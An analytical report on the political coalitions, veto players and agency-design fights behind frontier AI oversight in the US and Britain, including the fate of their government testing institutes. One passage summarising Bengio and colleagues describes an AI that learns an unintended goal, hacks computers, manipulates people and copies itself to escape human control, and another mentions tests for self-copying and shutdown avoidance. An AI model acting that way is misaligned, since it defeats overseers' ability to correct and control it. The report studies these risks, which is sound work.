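# Political Coalitions and the Design of Frontier AI Oversight Institutions

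## What an oversight institution is made of and who has the authority to create one

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify such companies by their revenue and by a compute threshold, the amount of training computation (for example, 10^26 operations) above which the rules apply. An oversight institution is a public or private body that examines these companies; the term also covers its legal powers, staff, budget and host organisation. Since 2021 governments have argued over which bodies should do this work and what they may do. Much of the argument is about who may inspect a developer and who may order it to stop.

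The power to assess an AI model and the power to stop its release can easily belong to different institutions or officials. A testing institute may examine a model before release but be unable to stop it, while a minister may be able to halt a release but have no staff who can tell whether the model is dangerous. Who gets which power depends partly on what people believe about AI and how well they organise, and partly on who holds formal authority, the legal power to adopt, amend, block or fund an institution. Political scientists have studied both influences for decades, mostly in older fields such as water, oil and workplace safety.

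### The design choices

Legislators can give an overseer the following five powers to act on problems it finds, either separately or together in one law.

| Power | What the overseer gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Published safety plans and incident reports | Any say over a release |
| Testing access | The model itself, to examine | A means of making the developer act on the results |
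| Audit | A check of the company's safety practices | The power to compel a repair |
| Corrective order | A binding instruction to fix a fault, or to slow or stop a system | Control before a fault comes to light |
| Pre-release approval, or licensing | A veto over each release | Nothing on paper, though it must judge every covered model in time |

Testing access can rest on a statute or on the developer's consent, and a developer that consents can change its mind.

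An overseer's initial resources and missions depend on where it is housed. A new agency has a single mission but no staff. An existing department has lawyers, inspectors and a budget, but its older missions, such as promoting the industry, can conflict with the new one. Legislators can instead use private auditors, such as independent verification organisations, which the government approves to check developers' safety practices. If such an organisation depends on fees from the companies it checks, it has a reason to be lenient. This is one way regulatory capture can happen, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public.

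An oversight institution that needs a new appropriation every year gives its opponents a yearly chance to cut its budget. A levy on developers provides steadier funding but makes the budget depend on how well the industry does. A director whom the president can dismiss at will follows the president's priorities more closely than a board with fixed terms. Legislators may also set a date on which the institution expires unless they renew it.

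The last choice is how far federal rules should displace state law, which is called preemption. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness from 0 (no duties) to 10 (a ban on new models), a federal rule sits at 4 and a state law at 7. If Congress makes the federal rule a floor, the state law stands, because a floor displaces only weaker state rules. If Congress makes it a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, the state law is displaced and developers in that state face only the federal rule at 4. Congress could also bar state rules and put almost nothing in their place, which would leave developers with a rule close to 0.

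### Beliefs, coalitions and resources

People usually approach these choices with a view of the whole problem and look for allies who share it, rather than fighting over each choice separately. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith built the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain disputes like this, in which people disagree about both goals and technical facts, and several levels of government have a say. In a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible explained that the unit of study is the policy subsystem, which is everyone who regularly tries to influence policy on one subject in one territory, including researchers, journalists and some judges as well as legislators, officials and lobbyists.

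The framework sorts beliefs into three tiers. Deep core beliefs concern human nature, the ranking of values such as liberty and equality, and the proper reach of government. People mostly acquire them in childhood and seldom give them up. Policy core beliefs apply deep core beliefs to a whole subsystem, and include views on how serious its main problem is and whether officials or markets should deal with it. Secondary beliefs cover narrower matters, such as the detail of a rule or the budget of one programme. In a dispute over AI, a general distrust of regulation is a deep core belief, the judgement that advanced models could cause a catastrophe is a policy core belief, and a preference for one compute threshold over another is a secondary belief.

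Compromise is easiest at the secondary level. Sabatier's example was the Lake Tahoe basin, where one side wanted to develop land and the other wanted to preserve it, but both might agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe. Similarly, two camps that disagree about whether AI developers need a regulator at all might still agree on how quickly a company must report an incident.

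An advocacy coalition consists of people from different organisations who share policy core beliefs and coordinate to a nontrivial degree. Sabatier expected two to five coalitions in any policy subsystem. In frontier AI, they include people who prioritise preventing large-scale catastrophe, groups more concerned with harm from systems already in use, and companies and officials who regard heavy regulation as the greater danger. Members tend to see their opponents as more powerful and malicious than they probably are, which Sabatier called the devil shift. It makes each coalition more cohesive and negotiation between coalitions harder.

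Critics have long questioned whether the framework gives enough weight to self-interest as well as beliefs, and the evidence Sabatier collected is mixed. A study of offshore oil leasing found that self-interest mattered more for organisations with an economic stake than for ideological ones. But in a study of marine reserves in California, shared beliefs predicted who coordinated with whom better than perceptions of power did. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) narrowed a corpus of 742 papers to 45 documents on how coalitions coordinate, and concluded that trust and access to resources matter alongside shared beliefs. A developer may therefore support a safety law because it believes in the law or because it expects the law to burden a rival, and its support alone does not show which.

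The framework also fits established disputes better than new ones. Sabatier designed it to explain change over a decade or more among specialists whose beliefs have settled. Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) noted that the literature leaves largely unclear how people organise and reach agreement in a new subsystem, probably because their beliefs on the new issue have yet to form. Frontier AI oversight was a new subsystem in 2021, so its coalitions may be looser and its alliances more unusual than the framework predicts.

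Coalitions need resources as well as beliefs. Sabatier listed six: formal legal authority, public opinion, information, supporters whom a coalition can mobilise, money and skilful leadership. Some resources can be used to gain others. Money, for example, pays for research and media campaigns and helps friendly candidates win office. The framework includes formal authority because officials, legislators and judges can be coalition members, and a dominant coalition typically has more of them than its rivals do. A coalition can gain authority by getting allies elected or appointed, or it can lobby whoever already holds office. Sabatier conceded that researchers had found these resources extraordinarily difficult to measure and add together, so claims that one coalition was "stronger" than another should be treated with caution.

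Sabatier described four paths to major policy change:

- An external shock begins outside the subsystem. The Iranian revolution of 1979 affected American car-pollution policy through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. A change of government could do the same to AI policy.
- An internal shock begins inside the subsystem, as the Santa Barbara oil spill did for petroleum. It casts doubt on the dominant coalition's own beliefs and confirms those of its critics. A serious accident with a developer's model would fall under this heading.
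- Policy-oriented learning is slower. New information and experience may take ten years or more to alter policy, and they change secondary beliefs far more readily than core ones.
- A negotiated agreement becomes possible when every side finds the status quo unacceptable, which the literature on dispute resolution calls a hurting stalemate. It is likelier when the parties have few other places to take their case.

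A shock makes major change possible but does not guarantee it. Someone still has to turn public attention into a statute, which requires votes and a signature.

### Why agencies come out weaker than their supporters wanted

An agency's design is still undecided after its supporters win the argument for creating it. Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in a 1989 chapter that the groups fighting over a policy also fight over the structure of the agency that will carry it out. Wikisum's *Moe*, a summary of the chapter by graduate students, quotes his claim that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

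Part of the damage comes from the agency's supporters. They know they may lose the next election, so they protect the agency from future politicians with rigid mandates, court-like procedures and as few political appointees as possible, rules they would not choose for efficiency alone. Opponents whose agreement is needed ask for appointments that leave room for political direction and for rights to present evidence, appeal and delay. They also want the agency to justify its decisions with "objective" assessments of the consequences. Presidents then add their own layer of structure because they want to control the bureaucracy.

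Moe studied three American regulators. At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, according to Wikisum, labour unions secured awkward mechanisms to force the agency to act, while business secured fragmented arrangements around it. He gave similar accounts of the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency. These cases show that competing interest groups can shape an agency's design, but three agencies from one country are too few to show how often this decides the outcome.

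For an AI overseer, the same tactics might produce a rule that suspends every corrective order until any appeal ends, or one that requires a cost-benefit study before each audit. But people who do not want to weaken the agency also ask for these provisions, because a right of appeal protects a developer from a careless regulator as well as from a competent one. The text of a clause seldom reveals its purpose, so a claim that it was meant to weaken the agency needs evidence about who asked for it and why.

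In *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), Moe stressed that whoever assembles enough votes can impose an agency on the losers, who cannot walk away as they could from a bad business deal. The winners therefore have no need to cooperate with them. The apparent conflict with Moe's earlier work can be resolved by asking whether the opponents can block the bill. They bargain over its structure if they can, and otherwise the winners write it alone.

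Moe also pointed out that once an agency exists, the power to block legislation helps its supporters rather than its opponents. Creating an agency takes a strong coalition, but a much weaker one can protect it, because any attempt to abolish it can be blocked at any of the same stages. An expiry date removes this protection, since the agency's supporters have to build a majority again to renew the law, while its opponents need only block the renewal.

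### Veto players and a worked example

A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a proposal. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines veto players as the individuals or groups who must agree before the status quo can change. Some, such as a president or a legislative chamber, hold that position under the constitution. Others are parties whose votes keep a governing coalition in office. Tsebelis argued that policy change becomes harder as veto players multiply, as their positions move apart, and as each collective player becomes more united. A single-party government in a Westminster system such as Britain's is the only veto player, while presidential and federal systems have several. The Russell Sage Foundation's profile of his research, *George Tsebelis*, adds that institutions affect the pace of legislative change more than its direction, and that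 officials and judges become more active when legislation stalls.

A small calculation shows how much one veto player can matter. The law now stands at 1 on the strictness scale, and a majority of legislators wants 8. They send the governor one bill, which she can sign or veto. She signs any bill that is at least as close to her own ideal as the present law is.

Suppose the governor's ideal is 4 and the present law is at 1. She accepts any bill no farther from her ideal than the present law is, so she accepts bills up to 7. The legislators cannot get 8, so they send her 7. If her ideal is 3 instead, she accepts nothing above 5, and the legislators send her 5. A one-point change in her ideal moves the law by two points, though no legislator has changed position. In general, a governor whose ideal g is above the status quo q accepts bills up to 2g − q.

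| Governor's ideal | Strictest bill she would sign | Resulting law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (no change) |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 |

If the governor's ideal is 3 or 4, persuading the legislators to want 9 instead of 8 achieves nothing. Once her ideal reaches 4.5, she is no longer the obstacle, and lobbying the legislature starts to have an effect.

The result depends on who makes the offer. The legislators give the governor a take-it-or-leave-it bill, written so that she barely prefers signing it to refusing. If she wrote the bill and they could only accept or reject it, she would propose her own ideal, they would accept it as an improvement on 1, and a one-point change in her view would move the law by one point. Real governors negotiate while a bill is still in the legislature, so the true ratio probably lies between those in the two cases.

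The model also assumes that everyone knows the governor's ideal. If the legislators think it is 4 when it is really 3, they send a bill at 7, she vetoes it, and the law stays at 1 when they could have had 5. Vetoes therefore occur in this model only when somebody misjudges. In practice, legislators sometimes send a bill they expect to lose, to make a governor take a public position, and governors consider donors and later elections as well as the bill itself.

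Other simplifications are easier to fix. If enough legislators would vote to override a veto, the governor's limit matters less. If a committee chair with an ideal of 2 must also agree, nothing above 3 passes, whether the governor is at 3 or at 4. The assumption of a single scale is harder to defend, because a bill sets a host, powers, a budget and perhaps an expiry date all at once. A governor might accept a corrective order in exchange for a shorter life for the agency, and a single number can't represent that trade.

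The numbers are invented, and nobody can observe a governor's ideal directly. An analyst who infers it from a veto cannot then use it to explain the same veto. The estimate has to come from other evidence, such as what the governor said before the bill arrived or the amendments her staff requested.

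## The coalitions and what each believes about AI risk

As with a governor's ideal, the evidence for a coalition's beliefs should come from what its members have said about AI in general, not from the bills they later supported. On that evidence, five groups stand out in the American debate over frontier AI: people who fear a catastrophe, people who want action on harm AI already does, people who fear heavy regulation more than AI, security advocates who fear China's progress, and conservative populists and family groups who distrust the technology industry.

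The groupings are an analyst's simplification. Many people belong to two or three of them, and they could be sorted in other ways. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, an online directory still in testing, for example, uses twelve categories based mostly on what people do, such as investing, research or government. Its creators complain that no public resource shows where all these actors stand on the main questions.

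### The catastrophic-risk coalition and its pause wing

Twenty-five researchers, including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, set out the case that AI poses catastrophic risks in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024), published in *Science*. Their argument started from the pace of development. Each year, investment in training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. If all three trends held, the effective computation used to train the leading models would grow about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5).

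Developers train a model by rewarding it, but the reward seldom captures everything they want, so the model may learn a goal they did not intend. They may find out only when the model is used in a situation its training never covered. A capable system with the wrong goal could break into computers, manipulate people or copy itself to other servers to escape human control. People might also give up control voluntarily, because a company that pays staff to check every AI decision can lose business to one that does not.

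Bengio and colleagues argued that testing cannot settle whether a model is safe, because a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proof by submitting a safety case, a structured argument that a system will stay within agreed limits, with claims that outsiders can check. They thought people who doubt the danger could accept this too, since it is easier to show that a system is safe when it cannot do much. They wanted an overseer with expert staff, access to models from the start of development, and the power to license or halt the most dangerous systems. They feared that the overseer would instead receive the results of voluntary tests shortly before a release and have no power to act on them.

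Their case depends more on how much is at stake than on a confident forecast. They concede that nobody knows how long the missing capabilities will take to develop and that researchers disagree about how extreme risks arise.

The coalition's pause wing wants to stop the most advanced development now. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants the United States and China to lead a group of countries that limits the size of training runs and tracks AI chips. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests a monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and an upper limit of 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 that some laws use. PauseAI, a campaign group, argues that no country or company will pause for long unless its rivals do, so it wants a treaty among all UN members and an agency like the International Atomic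 Energy Agency. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that compliance would be hard to verify, partly because inspectors would have to tell dangerous AI work from benign work.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) makes a milder proposal. Development above a compute threshold would continue under strict oversight, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause it if the risks became unacceptable. The pause wing doubts that this would work. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects merely keeping the option to stop later, because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late. The dispute within the coalition is therefore largely about whether clear warning signs will come in time.

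In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement that both sides of this dispute could sign. It asked governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people soon signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. In a press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement does not name a body to judge whether either condition is met, which probably made it easier to sign for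 people who want different institutions.

### The present-harms coalition

Civil-rights, labour, consumer and privacy groups focus first on people AI systems have already harmed. In a November 2023 speech in London, Vice President Kamala Harris agreed that existential threats demand global action, but added that some threats "are currently causing harm" and feel existential to the people affected. She then described people who had suffered from faulty and discriminatory systems.

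The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, also argues that talk of extinction drew attention away from enforcing existing laws and brought governments closer to the industry. Officials who wanted to prevent a catastrophe needed technical expertise, much of which the companies had, so the British and American AI safety institutes developed standards and tests with firms such as Anthropic and Scale AI. On this account, a testing institute that depends on the companies' cooperation can suffer from regulatory capture from the start.

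Many of the institutions this coalition wants already exist. They include consumer-protection and competition agencies that are independent of the president, courts that can hold developers liable, state laws, and rules on what AI the government may buy. Its members fear federal preemption of state laws and any scheme that lets a company certify its own model as safe and then use the certificate as a defence in court.

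Bengio and colleagues replied to the charge of distraction in advance, writing that addressing present and future harms is not a matter of "either/or" because the two often share causes and solutions. That is a reasonable answer about policy, but it does not fully address AI Now's complaint that politicians have limited attention. AI Now supports this complaint with examples but does not measure where attention went. It also criticised the industry for fighting a Californian bill on catastrophic risk, so it objects less to safety rules than to the companies' part in writing them.

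### The light-touch coalition

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told a British parliamentary inquiry that large AI companies must not be allowed to form a "government-protected cartel" based on speculative claims about risk. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) describes people who think this way as pessimistic about government and optimistic about technology. They expect new rules to suppress innovation and make it harder for start-ups to compete with established firms. If they are right, a licensing agency would reduce competition and might not make anyone safer.

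This coalition also has a technical argument, which Yann LeCun made in an interview while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) later analysed the interview. LeCun expected superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would give people time to develop countermeasures. He also expected advances to spread quickly through the industry, so that no single actor would keep a decisive lead, and said a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. Other optimists in the study argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it want to do harm, because engineers design it, whereas animals evolved.

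The coalition's leading members in government have included David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser. The coalition wants few rules, uniform across the country, and its members fear a federal licensing body and fifty different state regimes. They would rather give existing agencies more resources than create a new one, a position that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, both took.

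Critics use the capture argument against the coalition itself. Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, told The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, that the White House technology office was "basically captive" to the industry. Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser there, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. His background does not prove that the firm controls policy, but investors can benefit from a lack of rules, just as large developers can benefit from regulation.

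### Security advocates and conservative populists

Security advocates believe that the United States and China are competing for economic and military power, and that AI will decide the outcome. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed banning American investment in Chinese AI and trade in AI technology with China. He argues that the United States should restrict China's access to American chips. Members of this group clashed with the Trump administration over sales of Nvidia's chips.

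Belief in a race can justify either removing rules that slow American developers or putting those developers under closer government control so that rivals cannot obtain their models. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants both transparency from the companies and restraint from regulators. An oversight body built on this belief would probably sit in a defence, intelligence or export-control agency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user until the ban ended on June 30. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group critical of both the safety and the race arguments, reported complaints that the government's new model reviews involved classified tests and offered no appeal. Security advocates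 worry about open sales of advanced chips to China, and about regulation heavy enough to make the United States lose its lead.

Conservative populists and family groups often work with the security advocates, but for different reasons. Bannon is mainly concerned about jobs and thinks AI is eliminating the entry-level work where people in their twenties learn a profession. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies wants policy to protect children and family life. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, described the underlying disagreement as one over "what it means to flourish as a human being", a question that people who believe in a soul will answer differently from those who regard human nature as programmable. In Sabatier's framework, such a view is a deep core belief, and evidence about a model's abilities is unlikely to change it.

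Members of this group disagree about institutions. Toscano proposed an interagency working group on technology and the family, and a council where religious Americans would talk with Kratsios. Joe Allen, a writer allied with Bannon, wants states to "throw sand in the gears" of the companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee drafted a single federal rulebook with protections for children and creative workers. They share a fear of an overseer that the technology companies control, or of a federal law that ends state protections and puts little in their place.

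Nobody has shown how many people the populists, family groups and security advocates speak for. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes the internet safer for children, told The Daily Signal that together they make up over 80% of Trump's base, but he gave no source. In August 2026, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* covered Humans First, a group with Tea Party roots that claims to represent the same base. People familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

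### Two actors who do not fit

Bannon belongs with the populists and shares the security advocates' suspicion of chip sales to China. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists him as a supporter of the October statement, which Bengio and Hinton support too. In March 2026 he endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (part of America's largest union federation), the consumer group Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and PauseAI. He therefore has some connection to four of the five groupings. The declaration's supporters asked for independent oversight of highly autonomous systems with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override", but they have yet to settle which agency would hold that authority or how many state laws it could displace.

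The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, is also hard to place, for a different reason. Its hostility to large technology companies would usually put it in the present-harms coalition. Yet the British inquiry's report cited both its evidence and Andreessen Horowitz's for the point that large companies may use improbable risks to gain influence over regulators. Mehlman and Perault classed both organisations as sceptics of AI regulation. Both think large companies might capture a regulator, but the Open Markets Institute wants to break up those companies' power, while Andreessen Horowitz mostly wants government not to interfere.

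### Where the labs stand

The labs are even harder to place, because each has argued alongside different coalitions at different times. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that regulation was essential and suggested a federal agency for AI. AI Now noted that the company was lobbying against a state safety bill fifteen months later. In 2026, according to the Internet Governance Project, OpenAI's executives joined Anthropic's in privately warning officials that Chinese firms were "distilling" American models, or training their own systems on those models' outputs. Within about three years, OpenAI has made the arguments of the catastrophic-risk coalition, the light-touch coalition and the security advocates.

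Anthropic has stayed closest to the catastrophic-risk coalition, though it has hedged. When it eventually came to favor the same state bill, it wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs but that it was not certain. It also wants to deny China advanced chips. The Internet Governance Project calls this incoherent because an international slowdown would need China's cooperation. Chip limits and a slowdown can be compatible if the limits give the United States something to bargain with, but the limits may also make China less willing to negotiate.

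In July 2026, Google signed an open letter, organised by Nvidia, that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. More than 100 companies signed, and Anthropic did not. Google thus sided with the light-touch coalition on open-weight models, but its signature is little evidence of what testing or licensing it would accept for its own most advanced models, whose weights it does not release.

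Much of the public record on Meta and xAI comes from one prominent person at each company. LeCun's view that the catastrophic risks are overstated matched Meta's practice of giving away the weights of its Llama models, but he spoke for himself and has since left the company. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, but Bannon now counts him among the "accelerationists" with influence in the White House. LeCun's and Musk's remarks don't establish what oversight Meta or xAI would accept, and several labs changed their public positions again after the agent incidents of 2026.

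### Belief or commercial advantage

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to explain why some American states banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. In the AI version of this argument, safety researchers make the moral case for rules, and large labs benefit commercially.

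Regulation can benefit large labs because compliance takes a smaller share of their revenue. Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. A lab with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. A licence could be worth still more to the large lab. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that a "regulatory moat" also appeals to big companies because it moves the contest to a forum where they have political influence. The cost advantage disappears if the law exempts small companies. If companies with revenue below $500 million were exempt, the start-up would pay nothing and only the large lab would bear the cost.

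OpenAI's record fits the commercial explanation fairly well. Altman supported an agency when no bill was close to passing, and his company opposed a state bill that covered only the largest developers. AI Now has a slightly different interpretation, that the companies favoured regulation while politicians did and stopped when power shifted. In OpenAI's defence, a company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad, and a single reversal doesn't rule that out.

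Anthropic's positions on open-weight models and chip exports are consistent with both commercial interest and sincere fear of a catastrophe. Freely available models compete with the ones it sells, and chip limits hold back its Chinese rivals. But a company that feared a catastrophe would also worry about weights that nobody can recall once they are public, and about rivals with fewer safeguards.

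Stronger evidence of sincerity comes from individuals. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to slow automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. The Internet Governance Project treated the letter as Anthropic's position, but employees can believe something their employer does not act on. A sceptic could add that an internationally agreed slowdown would protect whichever companies were already ahead. Academic researchers with much less to gain have also asked for licensing, although several of Bengio and Hinton's co-authors had ties to AI companies.

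The two motives can exist in one company, and often in one person. A more useful test is whether a lab supports a rule that would burden it more than its rivals, and keeps supporting it when the rule is about to become law. Wheeler's warning applies either way, because a sincere company can also come to dominate its regulator.

### Why informed people disagree

Two research projects have tried to locate the disagreement about AI risk itself. One was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports on 11 "concerned" participants and 11 sceptics. All the concerned participants were experts in relevant subjects, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions.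 They read, made forecasts and argued for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to arrive by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. Their forecasts of severe harm from AI over a thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

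The researchers also asked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points. Sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger and gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A discovery that persuaded one group might therefore not persuade the other.

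The sample was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, referred many of the concerned participants. The forecasts also predate the agents of 2026, so they cannot show how either group would respond to those systems. But an earlier tournament with 169 participants had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change the views of either specialists or superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that the two groups performed about equally well overall on 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025. Success on short-term questions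 may be a poor guide to judgement about 2100, however.

Koçak and colleagues studied public argument instead. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast from episodes released between 2018 and early 2026. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and classified each "root" disagreement, meaning one that would remain if the speakers resolved all the others. For existential risk they compared 9,182 pairs, of which 82% had incompatible conclusions. The table gives the share of root disagreements of each main type. The expected share is what would result if people disagreed about each type of claim in proportion to how often they made it.

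| Type of claim in dispute | Existential risk | Expected | Job losses | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

LeCun's disagreement with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people cannot control superintelligence permanently, is typical. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions and human relationships, but the sample of those arguments was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

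These results cover podcast guests, many of them scientists and executives, but not the union officials, parents' groups or legislators who also fight over AI policy. Human reviewers found almost no errors in the extracted arguments they checked, but the software had to infer the values that people often leave unstated. The study may therefore underestimate moral disagreement, especially between the technology industry and the family groups.

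If the main dispute is about causes and forecasts, evidence could in principle narrow it, but the adversarial collaboration gives less reason to expect that soon. Its participants had the time, skill and goodwill to persuade each other and mostly failed, much as Sabatier's account of policy core beliefs would predict. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

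## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Governments could start testing models without settling this disagreement. In 2023 Britain and the United States each set up a body to examine the most capable models, and neither needed a new law to do so. Both bodies still exist, with new names and altered missions, but as of November 2026 neither had the power to make a developer hand over a model or withhold one from release.

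### Britain's institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models, with £100 million in initial funding. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just called for slowing the race towards superhuman AI. In November ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a research body inside the science and technology department. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

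All this took about seven months, because ministers needed only money they already controlled and researchers willing to join. The institute hired from AI companies and universities, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. Developers give it access to their models by agreement, often before release. The catastrophic-risk coalition therefore got expert public testers, but they lack the power to halt a dangerous system, a power Bengio and colleagues considered essential.

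In February 2025 the Labour government that had succeeded Sunak's renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the new name as part of a wider retreat from the language of AI safety. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That suited security advocates, and people who feared regulation probably found "security" less alarming than "safety". The catastrophic-risk coalition kept most of the tests despite the change of name. The present-harms coalition lost more, since discriminatory systems are one of its main concerns.

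The weakness of access by agreement became obvious in 2026, when the Trump administration stopped testing bodies outside the United States from examining the newest American models. The British institute needed the consent of the US government as well as the companies. On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* credited his lobbying for the reversal. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a summary of the official announcement, mentioned work with the developers and the US government.

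### The American institute and its changes of name

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies to report on the training of models that used more than 10^26 operations, and to report the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. It did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

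The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute soon afterwards, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. She left in February 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's order in January, within hours of taking office, and this ended the legal duty to report.

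The institute survived, probably because it belonged to an existing agency and the companies it had agreements with still wanted to keep them. The protection Moe described covers agencies created by a legislature, and Biden's supporters had no point in the process at which they could stop Trump.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the center's new tasks were to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, look for foreign influence in rivals' AI systems, and represent American interests against burdensome regulation abroad.

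The light-touch coalition gained a body whose mission included resisting regulation, and security advocates gained one that would study Chinese models. Conservatives angry about "woke AI" gained something too. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cited an earlier Wired report that managers had told staff to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Yet FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the body's main role was largely unchanged. It would still test models, develop voluntary standards and negotiate access with companies, so people who feared a catastrophe could still support that work, whatever they thought of Lutnick's speech.

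By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

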